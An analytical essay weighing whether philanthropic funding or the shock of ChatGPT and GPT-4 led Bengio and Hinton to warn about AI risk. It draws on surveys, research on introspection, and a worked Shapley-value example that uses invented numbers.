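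The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says that he has no role in its decisions. His later criticism of the institute also shows how little control he had. In March 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he publicly distanced himself from the institute and warned of an "authoritarian" approach to AI. The institute does make one exception, for Jaan Tallinn, to its rule that donors don't influence its positions. Tallinn paid for its first conference in 2015 and has sat on its board since it began.

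The two organisations had different main donors, and the largest donor to one of them now disagrees with it in public, so the idea of a single funder does not fit the facts. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that a few very rich people, who agreed about the importance of AI risk, could fund professional publicity for one side of a scientific dispute.

Hajian's charge about protecting big companies applies better to the executives who signed than to the scientists. In an online discussion of the *Statement on AI Extinction*, one participant pointed out that most of the signers were academics, who have no market position to defend. Another replied that a professor might still prefer warning about a distant danger, which takes only a signature, to confronting harms that their own work is already causing. That could be true of some signers, but it poorly describes Bengio, who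 has since reorganised his research around the danger.

The AI Impacts surveys are harder for the critics to explain. Researchers' typical estimate of the risk was no higher after the publicity than before it, so if the campaign was supposed to frighten AI researchers in general, it failed. It may have had more effect on politicians and the public, who are the critics' main concern. But much of the public was already worried before the Center for AI Safety released its statement. In an earlier poll that the center cited, 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future.

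### People who need the money more

Philanthropy probably has more influence on people without a laboratory or a famous name. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a former Green Party candidate in Canada, started reading books in 2015 that convinced him AI was a more important issue than climate change. In 2022 he received $104,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is linked to effective altruism and partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The grants helped him start an advocacy group, AI Governance and Safety Canada.

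He had held his opinion for about seven years before the money let him do much about it. Even with the money, only about 20 people came to the rally where he spoke in Ottawa in October 2023. He told The Logic that the letters Bengio and Hinton signed had played a huge part in changing the conversation, and that it was gratifying "to know that we weren't crazy".

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whose remark about academics craving funding appeared in the same investigation, believes effective altruist money influences whether junior researchers enter the field and what kind of research they do. This is more plausible than the claim that money changed Hinton's or Bengio's mind. A junior professor needs grants to hire students and keep a job, and Open Philanthropy set up its fellowships and university grants partly to draw such people into safety research.

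Cho was giving only a cautious impression, and choosing a research topic because there is money for it is different from coming to fear extinction. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to researchers' answers about risk, which counts against the idea that money had made junior researchers much more afraid. But few of those surveyed are likely to have held safety grants, so the survey could easily have missed an effect on those who did. Any such effect will matter more as some of them become the senior academics whom journalists ask for opinions.

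## How much difference did the philanthropy make?

How much philanthropy influenced Bengio and Hinton depends mainly on what they would have done if they had seen the new language models without first hearing the case for catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe that. Safety advocates have debated it, partly because the answer affects what they should fund next, but they have not agreed.

### Doubts among people who share the concern

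In a 2023 forum exchange, one participant argued that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made the danger credible by acknowledging it, and that if other companies had led the field, their leaders would have dismissed it as science fiction. Another participant replied that famous scientists had known the arguments all along, but years of explanation hadn't persuaded them to take the risk seriously until GPT impressed them. This participant thought they would have reacted the same way to an equally capable model from anyone.

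This fits Bengio, who heard the arguments for about nine years without becoming alarmed. But it assumes the scientists knew the arguments. Somebody had to tell them, and the participant did not say what the scientists would have thought of GPT if nobody had.

People who defend the earlier work make a bold claim or a modest one. The bold claim is that the work determined how scientists interpreted the shock, and that without it they might have welcomed GPT-4 as good news. If so, Bengio might still be calm in 2026 in a world without safety advocates. The modest claim is that the work led scientists to recognise the danger a year or two sooner than they otherwise would have. In that case, Bengio would be just as worried by now without the advocates, and the only difference would be that he hadn't given his early warnings.

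The argument resumed in 2026, when a commenter on the effective altruism forum responded to Matthews's essay *The AI people have been right a lot* by doubting that the safety movement had changed much. The commenter argued that *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings once language models improved. The commenter added that AI companies would have studied how their models work without encouragement, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands.

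The point about films is weak for senior academics. Bengio dismissed the "Terminator scenario", and Hinton enjoyed the film. Films may even have made the danger easier to ignore, since people often dismissed it as "science fiction". Bengio took the problem of control seriously after reading a technical argument by a colleague he respected, and a film could not have replaced that argument.

Other commenters answered by listing things effective altruists had helped build, such as government safety institutes, organisations that test models, and training programmes for researchers. One wrote that some of these would have existed anyway but others would not, and that getting them earlier is still better. Someone then objected that the list did not address the original doubt about what would have happened otherwise. The defender conceded that every example raises hard questions about credit, but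 thought common sense suggests that effective altruists helped, given how many important projects they had been involved in.

It is hard to tell how much difference the philanthropy made, though common sense suggests that it mattered. Involvement is easy to see, but an active movement will be involved in most of the important projects in its field, including those that would have gone ahead without it.

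### How far can people know what changed their minds?

Bengio and Hinton both say that more capable models changed their minds. Their accounts are a large part of the evidence against philanthropy as the explanation, but there are reasons to treat them with caution.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people could not report that something had influenced them. In one, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake, and it did not speed up when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who thought the sound was just noise, but their reports of how frightened they were did not change. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions largely by judging what would plausibly cause them,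 so they tend to identify the real cause only when it is noticeable and plausible.

ChatGPT was very noticeable and a highly plausible reason for a computer scientist to revise a forecast. A series of arguments with a student eight years earlier is much easier to overlook. People are most likely to misjudge what influenced them when the influence is subtle or distant in time, according to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, and earlier exposure to the arguments was often both.

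Newer work has found that people can know a good deal about how they made a decision. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports a set of studies in which people chose between options with several features and then said how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. But these were controlled choices with the relevant features in plain view. Bengio and Hinton have to work out which of many experiences over a decade led them to a new opinion, which is much harder.

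People's memories of their old opinions are also unreliable. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In the first of their two experiments, 128 of the students came back 7 to 11 weeks later, read a text that argued for one side, then gave their current opinion and tried to recall their original one. Those who had changed their minds tended to remember their original opinion as closer to their new one than it had been.

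If Bengio and Hinton made the same mistake, they would remember having always been worried. Instead, they describe a conversion, and people who do so are prone to a different error. Those who believe they should have changed exaggerate how much they have, according to *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*.

Three of the two men's recollections do seem to err in this direction: Bengio's of when he began to worry about careless people, Bengio's of how little attention he paid to Krueger, and Hinton's of having always assumed that more intelligent networks would be good. Each recollection makes the man seem less familiar with the arguments than the records show he was. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that both men's memories may understate their earlier exposure.

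Scientists also have a motive to credit evidence for changing their minds, because that sounds more respectable than crediting persuasive people they met at a conference that donors paid for. Suspicion of such influence grew after 2023, when critics began to say that a funded movement had manufactured the alarm. But Bengio also gives reasons that don't flatter his judgement as a scientist. He says that he avoided an uncomfortable thought for years and that love for his children overcame his resistance. This candour makes it less likely that he is hiding a funder's influence out of embarrassment, though he could still have forgotten influence that didn't embarrass him.

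Neither man names a grant as a reason, but this is weak evidence that grants had no influence if people seldom notice or admit such an influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that grants influenced a scientist, that he would mention the influence 30% of the time, and that he would never mention grants if they had not influenced him. The probability that he says nothing about grants is then 70% if they influenced him and 100% if they did not. An observer who hears nothing about grants should therefore lower the 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 1), or about 41%.

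Self-reports can also exaggerate what philanthropy did. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal, who works there, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder supported. The most common answer was university groups, which 25% named, while 20% named the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours and 4% named Bostrom's writing.

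Bergal warns that the funder found some participants through the programmes themselves, and that people may think of a funder's projects more readily when the funder is asking. The survey also left out people who attended the same groups and then did something else, so it can't show how often the programmes worked. It is weak evidence about professors, because a student choosing a first career gives up little by following an argument, whereas Bengio would have had to turn against decades of his own work. Still, the survey mostly covers influences from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that exposure could redirect young people before ChatGPT, even though it had not alarmed Bengio.

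### What dated records could show

Documents written at the time don't depend on anyone's later memory. The most useful would be two forecasts by the same scientist, one written shortly before ChatGPT's release, with reasons, and one a few months later. If the predicted date changed but the scientist's view of whether people can control AI did not, that would support the idea that earlier arguments had prepared the scientist to worry. If the view of control changed too, the scientist probably learned about the problem after ChatGPT's release.

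Bengio's public writing is mixed evidence on this test. In 2019 he was already unsure whether people could give machines the right goals, but in spring 2023 he worried first about misuse, and only later about losing control. His earlier exposure had apparently left him undecided about the question of goals, and he returned to it after the models alarmed him.

Private records could provide more evidence. Bengio's side of the 2015 discussion in his laboratory, and any notes from Open Philanthropy's planned calls with him during his grant, would show whether his opinion of the risk was moving before 2022. Messages between Hinton and Sutskever from 2022 and early 2023 might show whether they were discussing dangers, new models or both. For the wider field, AI Impacts could compare the answers of anyone who took part in both its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ask them what they had read about AI risk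 before ChatGPT.

Even perfect records of what Bengio thought in October 2022 and what he had read by then would not show what he would have thought in June 2023 if he had read none of it.

### A worked example

Arithmetic can show which unknown matters most, though it can't fill the gap either. The table uses invented numbers for the chance that a hypothetical senior academic like Bengio speaks out about catastrophic risk by the end of 2023. It covers four cases, depending on whether the academic had prior exposure and whether the capability shock happened.

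| | No prior exposure | Prior exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No capability shock | 2% | 5% |
| Capability shock | 40% | 70% |

With both causes present, as in the real world, the chance is 70%. Removing prior exposure lowers it to 40%, a loss of 30 percentage points, and removing only the shock lowers it to 5%, a loss of 65 points. The two losses add up to 95 points, but removing both causes lowers the chance by only 68 points, from 70% to 2%.

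The extra 27 points come from double counting. Exposure alone adds 3 points to the original 2%, and the shock alone adds 38. When an academic has both, the increase is 68 points, which is 27 more than the sum of their separate effects. Exposure and the shock cause those 27 points jointly, so removing either one removes all 27, and they are counted in the loss from each.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease due to several causes can add up to more than 100%. If smoking and asbestos together cause a cancer that neither would have caused alone, preventing either would have prevented the cancer, so the whole case counts toward each cause's share.

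The Shapley value makes the shares add up by averaging over both orders of arrival:

- Exposure adds 3 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. The average is 16.5.
- The shock adds 38 points if it comes first and 65 if it comes second. The average is 51.5.

The two averages sum to 68. Each equals the points that cause produces alone plus half of the 27 points that the two produce only together. On these numbers, the shock accounts for about three-quarters of the total and exposure for about one-quarter.

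Some of this exposure didn't depend on philanthropy. Bengio would have had Krueger in his laboratory without any grants, and Russell was worried before anyone funded him. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the academic would have had enough exposure anyway. The grants then account for only 20% of the 30 points attributed to exposure, or 6 points. Without them, the chance of speaking out would have been 64% instead of 70%.

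Bengio spoke out, so it makes sense to count only the cases where the academic does. In 100 worlds like the real one, the academic speaks out in 70, and in about 6 of those only because of the grants. The chance that the grants were decisive for someone who spoke out is therefore 6 / 70, or about 9%. This assumes that exposure never puts anyone off. Some academics did find safety advocates off-putting, so the true figures might include a few people the movement alienated and a few more it persuaded.

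The result depends heavily on the 40% chance that the academic speaks out after the shock without having encountered the arguments. The participants in the 2023 forum exchange disagreed about this same chance. Someone who thinks GPT alone changed the scientists' minds would put it close to 70%, while someone who thinks earlier work determined how they understood GPT would put it much lower.

| Chance with the shock but no exposure | Points lost without exposure | Points lost without the grants | Shapley share of exposure | Shapley share of the shock |
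|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| 40% | 30 | 6 | 16.5 | 51.5 |
| 65% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 64 |

Removing the shock costs 65 points in every row, so even a person who believes strongly in the value of earlier exposure can accept that nothing much would have happened in 2023 without the models. The grants' effect varies twelvefold. If *s* is the chance with the shock alone and *g* is the chance of enough exposure without grants, the effect of the grants is

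(1 − *g*) × (70% − *s*).

Both factors are uncertain, and errors in them multiply. The grants made a difference of 30 points if *s* is 10% and *g* is 50%, but only a quarter of a point if *s* is 65% and *g* is 95%. Hinton is probably closer to the second case than Bengio is, because he had little recorded contact with anything donors funded and already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine.

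The estimate also depends on the deadline for speaking out. An academic without prior exposure might catch up by reading the safety literature after the shock, as Bengio did in spring 2023. Suppose that by the end of 2025 the chance of having spoken out is 60% without exposure and 75% with it. Exposure then raises the chance by 15 percentage points instead of 30, and the grants raise it by 3 instead of 6. Philanthropy's main effect would have been to make the warnings earlier. That could still be valuable, since a scientist who became worried in 2025 would have missed governments' first summit on AI safety, in November 2023, and the international study of the risks that Bengio was leading soon afterwards.

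A gain of six percentage points may also matter more to a funder than it seems, because if the same grants reached 50 academics and had the same effect on each, about three more would speak out publicly. But the numbers in the example are for someone who was already fairly likely to speak out, and the gain would be smaller for many of the 50. Pineau, for example, shared in the 2017 grant and thinks the alarm is irresponsible.

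### Who should get the credit?

Whether to use the Shapley share or the loss from removing a cause depends on what the number is for. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes the question "what if?" from the question "why does it happen?" A funder deciding whether to pay for another conference is asking the first question and needs to know the expected change from paying. A historian explaining why Bengio spoke out is asking the second, and can say that exposure and the shock worked together without assigning a percentage to each.

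Counting everything that would be lost without their own gift can mislead donors who act separately. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) gives an example with two donors, Alice and Bob. If they support the same project, which needs both of them, it does 15 units of good, and each can claim all 15 because the project would have done nothing without their gift. If they support separate projects, each does 10 units of good, for a total of 20. Separate projects do more good overall, but each donor can claim more from the shared one.

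The Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and the people who promoted Russell's book could make the same mistake with Bengio. Each might reason that its own contribution was the last one needed to change his mind, and take credit for the whole change. They would then spend too much on reaching the same few famous professors and too little on people nobody else was trying to reach.

The Shapley value also has faults, because it can give credit to someone who only made things worse. A critic on the movement's forum illustrated this with the bystander who pushes paramedics aside and injures the patient while performing CPR. If saving the patient is worth 100 and the injury takes away 20, the bystander alone would achieve 80, the paramedics alone 100, and the two together 80, because the bystander gets in the way. The bystander's contribution is 80 without paramedics and −20 with them.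 The Shapley value averages the two to get 30, even though the paramedics did come.

It could also credit philanthropy for exposure that Bengio would have had anyway. *Shapley values an introductory example* is right that no method of assigning credit is mathematically correct. But for deciding whether the money changed the outcome, the 6 points are more informative than any share of the 68.

### Did philanthropy help cause the shock?

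In the example so far, the shock would have happened even without philanthropy. That may be false, because Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, and people worried about AI safety helped develop the methods behind ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy 2017). OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. It expected most of the benefit to come from having a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also hoped that close ties to a leading laboratory would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. The grant was therefore partly meant to influence what other researchers thought. It may have influenced Bengio in a way Open Philanthropy did not plan, by helping to pay for the line of research that led to the models that shocked him.

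Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Critics objected to the price almost at once. A reader of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) suggested that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and that no other organisation could absorb so much. Hoffman replied that this would mean disbelieving Open Philanthropy's own explanation.

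Whether the money sped up OpenAI depends on how much other money OpenAI had to spend. One forum participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. An organisation with $100 million would have a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million would raise that to 73%. With $1 billion, the chance would already exceed 99.9%, so the extra $30 million would hardly matter. OpenAI's founding donors, who included Musk, had pledged up to $1 billion, but OpenAI did not necessarily have that much to spend.

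Another participant, who had reread correspondence from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, was essentially certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The participant thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised investment and created its profit-making company before 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's move into business. The participant hoped that Open Philanthropy's presence on the board had slowed things down, but supporters of the grant have not been able to say publicly what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky later said he did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world, but called the matter highly debatable.

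The people may have mattered more than the money. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with human feedback, a method of learning from people's ratings that Christiano helped develop. He had worked on it there since 2017, with Amodei as his manager, because he wanted to make AI do what people intend. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a 2026 reply to Matthews, henryaj argues that this method was essential to building "the dangerous thing". henryaj adds that people close to effective altruism also worked out early how predictably language models improve with size, which gave companies the confidence to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. According to the reply, Amodei pushed to use all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer for the model that became GPT-3, while many colleagues were sceptical.

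In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argues that researchers have to try simple solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that companies would soon have used human feedback anyway because it makes products better. In a footnote added long afterwards in response to readers' comments, he guesses that his work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

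A commenter disputed another claim in the post, that human feedback was not yet very important commercially. The commenter argued that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in little except human feedback, and that it had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it easily, and that training it on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. In his view, people had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the time GPT-4 appeared.

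Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test of how much human feedback mattered. In early 2023 it behaved so erratically that the commenter called it commercially unviable, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without the full method. If they were right, human feedback mattered more than Christiano thought. He and the commenter were closer to agreement on the size of the effect. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the commenter put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that this was possible, and guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The commenter still thought that each dollar of the $10 billion would speed up dangerous research several times more than the average dollar spent on AI.

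A delay of weeks in the arrival of powerful AI could still have meant a longer delay before academics noticed how good the models were, but even that delay need not have been long. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and its progress in reasoning unsettled Bengio most. Hinton's shock came first from PaLM, a Google model. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, for reasons other than safety. It is therefore hard to attribute Hinton's alarm to a $30 million grant to OpenAI, although competition between the companies may have encouraged each to build larger models.

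Small doubts about whether the shock would have happened without philanthropy make a large difference to the total. In the worked example, the academic's chance of speaking out without the grants is 64% if the shock still happens and about 4% if it doesn't. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the shock would have come by the end of 2023 without philanthropy. The academic's chance of speaking out without philanthropy is then 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 4%, or 58%, and philanthropy's effect doubles from 6 points to 12. If the chance of the shock coming in time was only 50%, the effect rises to 36 points, most of it from philanthropy's role in bringing about the shock rather than from persuading anyone.

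The answer depends on what counts as philanthropy. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so donors in the broad sense, above all Musk and its other founding supporters, clearly helped produce its models. Open Philanthropy's share was small, and it probably had little effect on when the shock came. Christiano and Amodei were OpenAI employees, so their work is better attributed to the safety movement than to its grants.

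Some critics count DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as products of the movement, because concern about AI drew several of their founders to the subject. One forum participant suggested that, if so, the movement has probably done more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who blames it for the companies must also credit it for the people who now work on the danger. That is fair, but the credit doesn't necessarily offset the blame. If philanthropy alarmed Bengio by helping to build the models, it also hastened the danger he feared, and a donor who wanted a safer world could hardly count that as a success.
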